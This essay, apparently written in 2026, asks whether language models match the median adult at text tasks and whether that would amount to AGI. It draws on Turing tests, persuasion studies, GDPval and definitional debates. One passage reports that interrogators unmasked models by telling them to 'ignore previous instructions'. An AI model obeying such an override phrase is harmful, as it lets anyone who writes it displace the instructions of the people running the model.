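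The calculation is too pessimistic for any task in which somebody can notice and fix an error. By the same arithmetic, a human manager who got 98 per cent of steps right would succeed only 13 per cent of the time, and most managers surely do better than that. When the manager writes the wrong date, the roofer asks about it. If a manager gets 99 per cent of steps right and somebody catches four in five of the errors before they do damage, the rate of harmful errors falls from 1 per cent per step to 0.2 per cent, and the chance of completing the repair rises to about 82 per cent. Some errors are harder to undo, such as approving £9,000 instead of £900.

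### Do errors pile up in practice?

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether the steps are independent. They gave language models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, which requires no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest models got the first step right nearly every time. But when the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

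The models' accuracy on individual steps also fell as the run went on. To find out why, the researchers inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more wrong answers they inserted, the more mistakes a model made at turn 100, and this happened with larger models too. Mistakes therefore made further mistakes more likely, which would make the 37 per cent figure too optimistic.

Versions of Qwen3 that reasoned in writing before each answer did not have this problem, even when all the earlier answers were wrong. When the researchers gave models many words at once, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. The researchers warn that succeeding at this exercise is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks, which have many possible actions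 and often more than one correct plan.

The kind of step also affects reliability. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that a counter which a model writes down and reads back at every step stays correct where the running sum fails, because adding one is easier than looking up a number and adding it. A manager also has to recover when the roofer cancels, but the paper cites a 2025 finding by Laban and colleagues that models which take a wrong turn in a conversation do not recover.

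Evidence from more realistic tasks suggests that success rates decline differently for people and models as tasks get longer. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) proposed that an AI system has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a person. If so, a system with a 50 per cent chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25 per cent chance of completing a two-day task. His data came from METR, an organisation that compares AI systems with skilled people on tasks of different lengths, mostly in software and research.

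In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the proposal after another researcher reanalysed the data. The risk of failure seems to fall as a task goes on, and it falls more steeply for people. If h is the task length at which someone succeeds half the time, the revised formula is

chance of success at length t = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

A constant risk means k = 1. Ord gives about 0.6 for AI systems and 0.37 for people, which leads to these chances of success:

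| Task length | Constant risk | AI systems | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of h | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| h | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times h | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

On these figures, a model that equals people at tasks of a certain length would do better than them at much shorter tasks and worse at much longer ones. A test of short text tasks would show only the model's lead. The difference may be partly an artefact, since the human results pool people of different ability, and Ord noted in 2025 that pooling alone makes success decline more slowly as tasks get longer. He also warned that another formula fits the data slightly better and gives very different results for very short and very long tasks.

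### Indexing AGI by time

In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed defining AGI partly by task length. His "t-AGI" outperforms most human experts at most cognitive tasks when each expert has time t for the task. A one-second AGI would have to beat them at answering trivia questions and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. A one-hour AGI would also have to do problem sets, write short articles and handle most tasks in white-collar jobs. A one-month AGI would have to supervise large projects and become proficient in new fields. The time limit applies only to the human experts, so the machine can take any amount of time.

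Ngo chose experts, much as Morris and colleagues chose skilled adults, because most people have hardly any experience of most tasks. A system that beats most experts also beats the median expert, so his definition specifies a reference population as well as a length of task. In 2023 he estimated that existing systems were one-second AGIs, close to one-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from one-hour AGIs.

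One objection is that two tasks of the same length can make very different demands. A month-long job of summarising an enormous book can be split into chapters, but a month-long effort to work out how an unfamiliar machine operates can't be divided so neatly, because each discovery changes what to try next. Ngo answered that a really good summary would also require a month of building up connected ideas. He expected AI systems to master tasks of similar length closer together in time than one would otherwise predict, though not all at once.

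For the building repair, t is ambiguous, because the job might take a manager five hours of work spread over three weeks. An expert given only five hours could not finish it, since the roofers take days to reply. But if t means three weeks, the repair is grouped with tasks that take three weeks of full-time effort. The number of steps depends mostly on the hours of work, while the demands on memory and timing come from the weeks the repair spans.

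"Language models match people at text tasks" is a series of claims, one for each length of task. Short written questions can support the claim for tasks that take seconds or minutes, and long exams can support it for tasks that take a few hours. That evidence doesn't establish that a model could handle a longer task, such as getting a roof repaired.

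## How language models compare with people on text tasks

Premise 1 is that current language models at least match the median person at text tasks. Testing it requires human scores, which researchers usually get from either ordinary adults, such as paid online survey takers, or professionals. Only scores from ordinary adults can show where the median is. If a model beats professionals, that is indirect evidence for the premise, because a model that drafts a contract better than most lawyers also drafts it better than most adults. Losing to professionals is no evidence either way, since most adults would lose too.

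### Reading and language

The simplest test would be to give a current model the literacy questions from the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills and look up its percentile. In 2021 the OECD instead asked experts whether computers could answer the survey's questions. *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* reports that they thought AI could outperform 90 per cent of adults in literacy and 57 to 88 per cent in numeracy, and that they expected it to solve both tests completely by 2026.

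In the survey's 2023 results, a reader who outperforms 90 per cent of adults scores in the lower part of Level 4, about 70 points above the median. But no computer took the test, and the experts gave their opinions the year before ChatGPT came out. If they were roughly right, AI could already read better than the median adult in 2021, and the far stronger models of 2026 presumably can too. An actual test would be more convincing, but it would have to be set up carefully. For instance, part of the difficulty of the recycling question is deciding which of six web pages to open. A model that received all six pages as one block of text would skip that step, and its score would overstate its ability.

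The OECD's AI Capability Indicators rate AI on nine scales of five levels each. On the language scale, the OECD puts the most advanced language models at roughly Level 3 and Apple's Siri at a low Level 2. Systems at Level 3 reliably interpret and produce correct meanings, and they show some problem solving, logic and social reasoning. According to the OECD, the most advanced models excel at world knowledge but struggle with reasoning, learning and nuances of language.

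The five levels aren't percentiles, so Level 3 doesn't necessarily correspond to the middle of the human range. Level 4 requires knowledge on the scale of the whole web and a highly diverse set of languages, which no person has. Level 5 requires lifelong learning, which people do all the time, but it also requires picking up any language on the fly from a small amount of data, which nobody can do. The median adult doesn't fit any one level, so knowing a model's level isn't enough to place it above or below that person.

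The ratings also cover only systems released up to the end of 2024, according to the OECD's *From PISA to AI*. The OECD published them as a beta version and invited comments from AI researchers and policymakers.

### Passing for a person

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes a test in which interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. Each interrogator used a split screen to exchange messages with a person and a machine at once, and had five minutes to decide which was the person. The interrogators and the humans who competed with the model were ordinary people, made up of 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human. Guessing would give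 50 per cent.

| Machine | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with a persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without one | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without one | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

In a Turing test, GPT-4.5 seemed human more often than real people did when it was told to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen point out that a machine must appear more human than half of the people it competes with to succeed, which is about as close as a Turing test comes to a comparison with the median person.

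The bottom two rows show why this is weak evidence about premise 1. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows fixed rules, did about as well as GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o can summarise a report, translate it and answer questions about it, and ELIZA can do none of those things. The test therefore can't be measuring how well a machine does text tasks.

The interrogators asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games and made small talk in 61 per cent. Those who cited a witness's lack of knowledge were among the most accurate, so ignorance was a good sign that a witness was human. A model with more knowledge than most people therefore has to show less of it to pass as human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models won because they made mistakes as a person would.

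The persona raises a further doubt, because the researchers chose it after trying five prompts and seven models. They reply that every AI system needs some instructions, and that a model without any would reveal that it was an AI. That's a fair answer to the charge of cheating, but the models still couldn't work out for themselves how to seem human, even though the shorter prompt told them they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator.

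People used to do better than language models at passing for human. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) used an easier format, in which the interrogator talks to one partner at a time. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time and real people 67 per cent of the time.

The median five-minute game in the newer test had only eight messages, so Jones and Bergen ran a 15-minute version with 205 people recruited through Prolific. Because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Interrogators picked it as the human in 59 per cent of 150 games.

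Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a still longer test in Finnish in May 2026, with games lasting 30 to 100 minutes. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and because everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language. In earlier research, even second-generation Somali Finns found it hard to pass as majority Finns. This time the model wrote its own persona from the instructions that human players received. Of 36 judges, 17 correctly identified the human, 16 mistook the model for the human, and three were undecided.

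The researchers score this as

(correct − incorrect) / all = (17 − 16) / 36 ≈ 0.03

where 1 means that every judge was right and 0 is what guessing would produce. By their criterion the model passed, because 0.03 does not differ significantly from 0. But 36 games are too few to show that it was as convincing as a person. The spread of the judges' results gives a 95 per cent interval from about −0.30 to 0.36, and at the upper end judges would be right roughly two times in three. The sample also came from a university's list of volunteers.

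The judges did best when they probed for known limits of language models and worst when they relied on language, often because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. Colloquial Finnish is no longer good evidence that a Finn wrote something, so in this one respect the model has caught up with native speakers.

### Persuading strangers

Persuasion is a better test for premise 1, because the person has to accomplish something with text and the result is measurable. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked participants to rate their agreement with a stance on UK policy from 0 to 100. Each participant then had a typed conversation with a person or a language model, without being told which, and rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing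 the change in ratings with that of a control group that had chatted with an AI about something neutral.

The ordinary adults were a representative UK sample of 132 people from Prolific. They moved opinions by 4.7 points on average, and the models moved opinions 8.2 points more than they did. The whole project ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and used Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

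Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how much individual persuaders differ. Their estimate implies that a randomly chosen layperson has less than a 0.1 per cent chance of being more persuasive than the models, which would put the models above the 99.9th percentile of ordinary adults at this task. The exact figure is uncertain because each layperson held only about eight conversations, too few to measure anyone's ability well. The researchers therefore used a statistical method that pulls individual results towards the group average. When they left that step out, three of 318 estimates, covering laypeople and debaters, were nominally above the AI's, compared with about 16 expected by chance alone.

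The models therefore seem to rank far above the median person, though their exact position is uncertain. The sample probably makes the comparison harder for them, because people who sign up to hold typed conversations for money are likely to write more easily than adults in general, a quarter of whom read below Level 2. On the other hand, the laypeople had no time to prepare and little to gain, since the only bonus was £10 for the best tenth.

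### Debaters and fundraisers

The same project tested people with much more skill and much better incentives.

| Persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tenth in an earlier persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

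All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI and could look up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages with more facts, but the improvement in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

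The fundraisers did no better when the task was closer to their own job. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the fundraisers' firm had collected more than £800,000. Compared with the control group, the fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence.

The models' main advantage was volume. A model wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models were exactly as persuasive as the coached debaters. Those debaters were about twice as persuasive as ordinary adults. So although the limits wiped out the lead over trained experts, they would apparently have left a lead of some five points over ordinary adults. (That figure compares different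 parts of the project, so it is rougher than the others.)

The researchers think producing more text makes a model more persuasive because it lets the model make more factual claims. Across the groups, persuasiveness rose closely with the number of claims. But the models with limited length and speed made about 12 claims per conversation, and the coached debaters had the same effect with fewer than five, so the debaters must have been doing something else well.

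Most of the persuasion wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4. They detected no remaining effect on donations. The experiments also covered only strangers typing to each other, and a friend or a trusted doctor might be more persuasive than the fundraisers were.

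### Professional work

OpenAI's GDPval covers a much wider range of work than persuasion. Its 1,320 tasks, of which 220 are public, come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. They are based on work supplied by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. In October 2025, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) concluded in *GDPval* that the best models were approaching these experts in the quality of their work. Two months later, Arora (2025) reported in *GDPVAL* that GPT-5.2 had a win rate of 70.9 per cent against professionals.

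OpenAI counts ties along with wins in such figures, so two equally good professionals would each score above 50 per cent if any of their contests were ties. If a fifth were ties, each would win 40 per cent and tie 20 per cent, for a score of 60 per cent. A score of 70.9 per cent is still above that, but by less than it is above 50 per cent.

GPT-5.2's win rate of 70.9 per cent is the share of contests it won, not the share of professionals it outperforms, so it does not put the model at the 71st percentile of professionals. A model that beat every professional in seven occupations out of ten and lost to every professional in the other three would score about 70 per cent. A model with a 70 per cent chance of beating any given professional would score about the same. The difference between the two would matter to an employer.

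A model that often matches experienced professionals on GDPval's tasks is ahead of the median adult at those tasks. But they aren't all text tasks. One public task requires a diagram of a band's stage, with icons for amplifiers and microphones. The tasks also come with instructions, context and reference files, so they don't test whether a model notices that something is missing. OpenAI admits that GDPval covers only a very limited number of the tasks in real jobs, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*.

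More recent scores compare models only with each other. *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, reuses OpenAI's tasks and ranks models by Elo, the rating system used in chess. In November 2026 its top three were Claude Opus 5.5 with 1866 points, Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Those differences are well within the margins of error.

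The scale is fixed by giving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1600 points. By the usual Elo formula, Claude Opus 5.5 should win against it about 82 per cent of the time:

1 / (1 + 10^(−266/400)) ≈ 0.82

This calculation includes no human scores, so it doesn't show whether the models are better than professionals. All of them would be better if professionals scored 1500, and all would be worse if professionals scored 2000. Newer models also don't always do better than older ones. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on an earlier version of the benchmark. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with Sol's 45.

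Question sets for frontier models pose a similar problem even when they come with human scores. GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult science questions with four options each. According to Artificial Analysis, experts with doctorates get 65 per cent right, and skilled people from outside the field get 34 per cent, even with access to the web. Guessing would get 25 per cent right. The median adult would presumably score close to that, so any model that does well on GPQA is ahead of the median adult, and such a test can't reveal text tasks at which the model is behind.

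### Errors within text

If premise 1 is false, a language model should fail on text tasks that ordinary people handle easily. Critics usually point to invented facts, misplaced confidence, missed details in long documents and errors on simple puzzles. A weakness counts against premise 1 only if it is worse in the model than in the median adult, which is harder to establish than the weakness itself.

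Whether language models get facts wrong more often than people depends on the model. In the persuasion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to pick out factual claims from the conversations and check them on the web. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

A model can match a person's error rate and still give readers more false claims, because it makes more claims. The debaters made about three checkable claims per conversation before coaching, and the models made about 37. If one claim in ten were false on both sides, a conversation with a debater would contain 0.3 false claims on average, and a conversation with a model would contain 3.7, about 12 times as many. Readers didn't catch the false claims either, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether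 the reader felt lied to.

Legal work is the obvious place to look for invented citations. Artificial Analysis runs a test of 120 legal tasks that gives no credit to work containing a serious fabrication, as a court might. But the test grades models against a standard and doesn't compare them with junior lawyers or the public, so it can't show whether models or people fabricate more.

Models and people are even harder to compare on confidence. Confidence is well judged if answers given with 80 per cent certainty are right about 80 per cent of the time. Ordinary people don't set an especially high standard. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute test, the students had some idea of how well they had done at spotting the machine, but the participants from Prolific did not. Finnish judges who looked for signs of a personal life, one of the better methods, were less sure of their final verdict than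 other judges. Neither study asked the models how sure they were, so the results cover only people.

For long documents, scores are available for models but not for people. Artificial Analysis reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra met every criterion on 31 per cent of its attempts at a test of reasoning over long professional documents, compared with 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This all-or-nothing scoring is harsh. If a task had ten independent criteria, a model that met each one 89 per cent of the time would meet all ten only 31 per cent of the time. An ordinary adult might well do worse, given that the median reader struggles with a six-page website.

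Human scores for such tests take a long time to collect. Another of the company's benchmarks uses documents of up to 100,000 tokens (word fragments), or around 75,000 English words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need five hours to read one. Testing 100 ordinary adults on a single question would take 500 hours of reading, and many would lose concentration long before the end. It is not obvious whether a bored reader's score should count as a measure of human ability.

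The strongest evidence against language models matching the median person would be failure on simple written puzzles that most people solve, because the median person solves those too. The OECD's problem-solving scale gives the critics some support. The OECD rates language models at Level 3 for handling problems written in everyday language but nearer Level 1 for the kinds of problems they can deal with. It describes them as brittle and lists common sense and spatial reasoning among the remaining difficulties. But these ratings are expert judgments of systems from 2024 or earlier and do not include a percentile, and developers have since had nearly two years to work on the problem.

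In Jones and Bergen's Turing tests, interrogators were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as random letters, or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. The models seem to have imitated people's reactions to nonsense poorly. But few interrogators tried these tactics, and those who did may have been better interrogators to begin with.

### Where the median adult stands

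The table below compares models with the median adult. "Probably" marks an inference from experts' opinions or from a comparison with professionals. "Not established" means the evidence above lacks either a human score or a model's score for the same task.

| Text task | Models compared with the median adult | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reading for information in short texts | Probably above | Experts' judgements from 2021 |
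| Writing to persuade a stranger | Above | 132 ordinary adults, models of 2024 to 2026 |
| Seeming human in a chat, with a persona | Near or above | Turing tests with GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and ChatGPT 5.2 |
| Seeming human in a chat, with minimal instructions | Below | GPT-4.5, picked as human in 36% of games |
| Professional documents with all materials supplied | Probably above | GDPval, GPT-5.2 against professionals |
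| Getting facts right in an argument | Above or below, depending on the model | Fact-checks of the persuasion experiments |
| Judging one's own certainty | Not established | Human results only |
| Finding every relevant detail in a long document | Not established | Model results only |
| Solving simple written puzzles | Not established | Ratings of systems from 2024 or earlier |
| Summarising and translating | Not established | No separate human scores |
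| Managing a project over several weeks | Not established | No test of comparable length |

Given this evidence, a defender of premise 1 can reasonably claim that models beat the median adult at many text tasks that come with the necessary information. To claim that models do so at every text task, the defender would need human scores for the last five rows and a model that seems human without being told how.

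## Whether matching the median person is enough for AGI

Even a model that matched the median adult at every mental task, not just text tasks, would be AGI only if premise 3 is true. No test can settle that premise, because it is about what "AGI" should mean. People can still argue about it reasonably, by considering how well a definition fits earlier usage and whether it picks out something important.

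### Breadth as the threshold

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig treat generality as the key property of AGI and list five ways in which the models of 2023 were already general. The models covered any topic that people had written about online, and they performed many kinds of task, from telling stories to customer support. Some processed images and sound as well as text. Large models conversed in dozens of languages and could translate between pairs of languages even without example translations for those pairs in their training data. Users could also explain a new task in the prompt. In one of the essay's examples, a user asks for "equiantonyms" and defines them as opposites with the same number of letters, such as "give" and "take".

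The ENIAC is a good comparison because it could take on newly described tasks. Users could program it with sequences, loops and conditions, which made it general-purpose, unlike earlier machines such as the Differential Analyzer. Later computers were faster and more reliable, but no more general. A translation program, by contrast, is narrow however well it translates, and so is a program trained on fifty tasks, because its engineers chose all fifty.

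Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's argument hardly depends on the median. They claim the models are competent, but a system that can attempt anything would be general even if most people beat it at most things, just as a slow computer is still a general-purpose computer.

Demski proposes testing whether a model shows at least middling competence at a newly invented task it was never trained on. He says it probably will, and asks what more anyone could reasonably want. He thinks people who call the models stupid are comparing them with experts. His example is a man who asked GPT-4 how to earn as much as possible from $100. Two months later the man had a website with one comment and no sales, but most people given $100 wouldn't have built a business either.

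In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis accused Agüera y Arcas and Norvig of shifting the goalposts. Marcus and Davis pointed out that many inventions have uses that nobody planned. Engineers developed graphics chips for video games, and people later used them to train neural networks and mine cryptocurrency. Scientists built the World Wide Web to share papers, and it became a place to shop, but nobody calls either invention an AGI.

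But a graphics chip can mine cryptocurrency only after a programmer works out how and writes the program. Someone who asks a language model for equiantonyms only describes the result, and the model has to find a way to produce it. That is much closer to what a person does with an unfamiliar job.

Marcus and Davis also argued that if language models were really AGI, everybody would use them for everything, whereas roboticists and planners in 2023 mostly used other methods. But a general intelligence doesn't have to be the best choice for every task it can do. People have general intelligence, and companies still use calculators to add up invoices.

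Their point about reliability is better. The models of 2023 couldn't multiply five-digit numbers or follow the rules of chess, although their training data presumably explained how to do both. Models have since overcome those particular failures, but breadth without reliability still isn't enough, as Morris and colleagues also objected. Matching the median person would at least require a model to be about as dependable as that person, which "generality" alone doesn't require.

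### The ordinary person as the standard case

A more direct defence of premise 3 starts from the people we already call intelligent. One defender on LessWrong notes that if AGI must be able to do anything a human can do on a computer, it must match Einstein, because "a human" includes him. Nearly everybody fails that test, so the definition requires genius even though it seems to describe ordinary human ability.

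The same defender would reserve "AGI" for more ordinary levels of ability and call a system that equalled the very best people superintelligence. "Strong AGI" can do the average person's computer work, while "weak AGI" reasons as well as a person but may lack other abilities, such as long-term memory or perception. These labels distinguish how well a system reasons from how much of a person's ordinary work it can do, a distinction missing from premise 3. A model could match the median person in reasoning and still be only a weak AGI.

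Chen and colleagues argue that critics demand more from machines than from people. Johnson reports that their article sorts the evidence for general intelligence into three tiers. The lowest is the Turing test level, which covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is the expert level, which includes olympiad medals, and the third is the superhuman level, which covers revolutionary scientific discoveries. Most people never get past the lowest tier, and nobody doubts that they have general intelligence. Chen and colleagues argue that since current models reach the expert tier, it would be a double standard to deny that they have general intelligence too.

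This reasoning assumes that people have general intelligence. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) questions whether they do and calls AGI a flawed concept even in its most coherent form. According to a passage quoted by a commenter on Daily Nous, Chen and his colleagues consider the view that people lack general intelligence coherent but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. Setting it aside seems reasonable here, because anyone who holds it would reject a human standard for AGI at any percentile.

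In Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser attacks the definition that Chen and his colleagues start from, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. "Cognitive" often just means "requiring intelligence", which would make the definition circular. They can avoid this by listing the tasks, and they do name some areas, including mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, but the argument then depends on what belongs on the list.

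In *Do we already have AGI?* (2026), Todd argues that language models don't match the median person. He agrees that they beat most people at many things, but says they are worse than almost everyone at learning from long experience, knowing how confident to be, dealing with somebody who is trying to cheat them, and managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom.

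Chen and his colleagues remark that no individual can do every cognitive task, but this doesn't excuse a model's failures at tasks that every adult can do. Suppose there are 100 mental tasks, and each adult can do 60 of them. Everybody can do the same 40, and the other 20 vary from person to person. A model can do 80 of the 100, which is more than any adult, but it fails at ten of the 40 that everybody can do. Some adults can't do the other ten tasks it fails at either, so we can excuse those failures, just as we excuse a surgeon who can't play the violin. That reasoning doesn't apply to the ten tasks that everybody can do.

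A defender of premise 3 therefore has to show that models can do those common tasks or explain why general intelligence doesn't require them. Todd's list is his own assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. It includes no human scores and may no longer describe the strongest models.

Some people reply that language models already have the raw intelligence and that developers only need to build the right software around them. Todd answers that some of the gaps look like gaps in skill, and that if nobody has built the software yet, nobody has built AGI yet. His second point is good if AGI means a working system, but weaker if it means a capacity, because we would say that a person without a telephone can organise a builder and just needs a telephone.

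Todd also objects to the comparison group, because employers usually hire a specialist rather than a random person. This is a reason to compare a model's bookkeeping with the median bookkeeper's, as "Levels of AGI" does, rather than the median adult's. But employers also hire people with no experience and train them. They are then paying for the ability to learn the job, which neither the median adult's current score nor the median bookkeeper's measures.

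### The expectations behind the word

*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to Chen and his colleagues, criticizes them for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The difference matters because "AGI" has picked up associations that "general intelligence" lacks.

Demski says people who worry about AI risk often ask for the "time to AGI" when they want to know how long until a catastrophe becomes unavoidable. He thinks they have no right to use "AGI" for whatever frightens them, because the term belongs to the researchers who introduced it as a contrast to narrow AI.

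One reply on LessWrong is that people have read for years that AGI could kill everyone, so they will think of a system that powerful when they hear the term. On this view, human intelligence matters mostly because of what exceptional people do with it, and a machine with average abilities has little to do with the original concern. The defender of average-person definitions answered that the best-known warnings were about superintelligence, which is also the title of Nick Bostrom's book on the subject.

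Earlier definitions don't clearly favour either side. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, wrote that human-level AI would mean machines could do most of the tasks people perform for pay. He recommended building systems that could be taught any of the thousands of human jobs. That standard is much higher than "not narrow", but it doesn't require genius or a catastrophe. It is closest to the idea of a trainable employee.

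Demski accuses people who deny that current models are AGI of moving the goalposts, and Marcus and Davis accuse people who say the models are AGI of the same thing. Marcus and Davis also asked Shane Legg, who helped popularise the term, about the 2023 essay, and they report that he agreed it had lowered the standard for AGI. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make a similar complaint about Chen and his colleagues. They argue that AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence in new situations, and that some recent writers have replaced this with success on benchmarks.

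Standards have also moved in the other direction. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes how chess was a proxy for thinking until Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, after which it suddenly mattered less. But changing a test can be justified. People had used chess as a sign of wider ability because humans who played it well could usually do many other things. Deep Blue played well without those other abilities, which was a good reason to stop using chess that way.

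Todd's main reason for keeping a demanding definition is practical. A system with narrower abilities than a person's is a tool that makes workers more productive, whereas one that could do almost everything a person can would be more like an addition to the workforce and could also do research, including on AI. He fears that announcing AGI now will make people underestimate these effects, because they will see that life is much the same and conclude that AGI was never a big deal.

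But the effects he lists require different levels of ability. Millions of cheap systems that could do whatever the median adult can do would transform the market for ordinary office work, but they wouldn't speed up physics much, because the median adult can't do physics research. So the median is about right if AGI means "able to replace ordinary workers", but far too low if it means "able to accelerate science". To replace ordinary workers, a system would also have to match their work as well as their exam answers.

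Economic data can't yet settle the question. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI automation will raise total factor productivity, a measure of how much an economy produces from its labour and capital, by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. They use it as evidence that benchmark scores overstate what the models can do. But the estimate is a forecast, published in 2025, and companies can take years to reorganise around a new technology, so even a capable one may have little economic effect at first, as with the ENIAC computer in 1945.

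### Working out what to do

François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks it was not prepared for (Aguilera Briones, 2026, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*). He rejects performance as the measure of intelligence. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has put a similar idea more informally, saying that AGI is about being able to figure out something you don't yet know how to do, rather than knowing how to do a great many things.

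If two people translate a page of Basque equally well, a translation test gives them the same score, even if one studied the language for six years and the other for six months. On Chollet's view, the faster learner showed more intelligence, but the score doesn't reflect this because the test doesn't record how long each person studied.

This objection would apply equally to the 90th or 99th percentile. If a model can get high scores through enormous preparation, it can meet a higher bar with more preparation. Chollet's puzzles are an attempt to measure the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Each one shows a few examples of an unfamiliar rule, usually applied to a grid of coloured squares, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. He designed them to be easy for people and hard to solve from memory.

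Chen and his colleagues argue, in a reply quoted in the comments on Daily Nous, that efficient learning and intelligence are different things, since a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is just as good as one who took a single year. The philosopher Elisa Freschi objects in the same discussion that the comparison ignores the scale of the difference. An infant learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the text used to train a language model, and she thinks the simplest explanation is that the infant recognises patterns while the model relies on the sheer amount of data.

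The chess example is convincing as long as the rules stay the same. If they changed, most people would bet on the player who had needed only a year to learn. General intelligence is supposed to help with this kind of change, so learning speed is relevant to it. But the amount of training data a model needed is an imperfect measure of how well it will adapt to the next change. A model that needed trillions of words may still learn a new rule from three examples in a prompt.

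Demski and Chollet disagree less than they seem to. Both care about performance on new tasks, but they differ over how new the tasks really are. A user who invents a word game may believe it is new, even though the training data contain hundreds of similar games. Marcus and Davis made the same point about law exams in 2023, when nobody outside OpenAI knew how many of those exams were in GPT-4's training data.

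Chollet's approach risks measuring aptitude for one kind of puzzle, as Aguilera Briones points out. Defenders reply that the puzzles are deliberately varied and easy for humans, so failing them reveals a real gap. It does, but passing them would be weaker evidence of general ability, just as playing chess well turned out to be.

This view also doesn't specify how good an AGI has to be at figuring things out. The LessWrong defender accepts Byrnes's idea but complains that he sets the level at genius. Ordinary people constantly learn things, such as how to use a new phone, a colleague's filing system or the rules of a card game. So premise 3 could be revised to count a system as AGI if it learns unfamiliar tasks as well as the median person does, given the same explanations and a similar amount of practice. This version fits Nilsson's trainable worker and is much harder to dismiss as a lowered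 standard. However, the scores that support premise 1 are for familiar kinds of tasks, so they don't show that current models meet the revised standard.

### Judging only by results

Other critics doubt that behaviour could ever be enough. On Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin describes an imaginary look-up table that lists a suitable reply to every possible typed conversation. The table would do as well as a person in any test that uses a keyboard, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin admits that it would have to be larger than the visible universe, but he thinks this doesn't matter because the example is only meant to show that the right outputs don't guarantee intelligence.

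He adds that when we hear another person talk sensibly, we infer intelligence partly because we know the speaker is human and works roughly as we do. He compares this to shopping for fruit. A glance is usually enough, but a shopper who knew that many people were making imitation fruit would look more closely.

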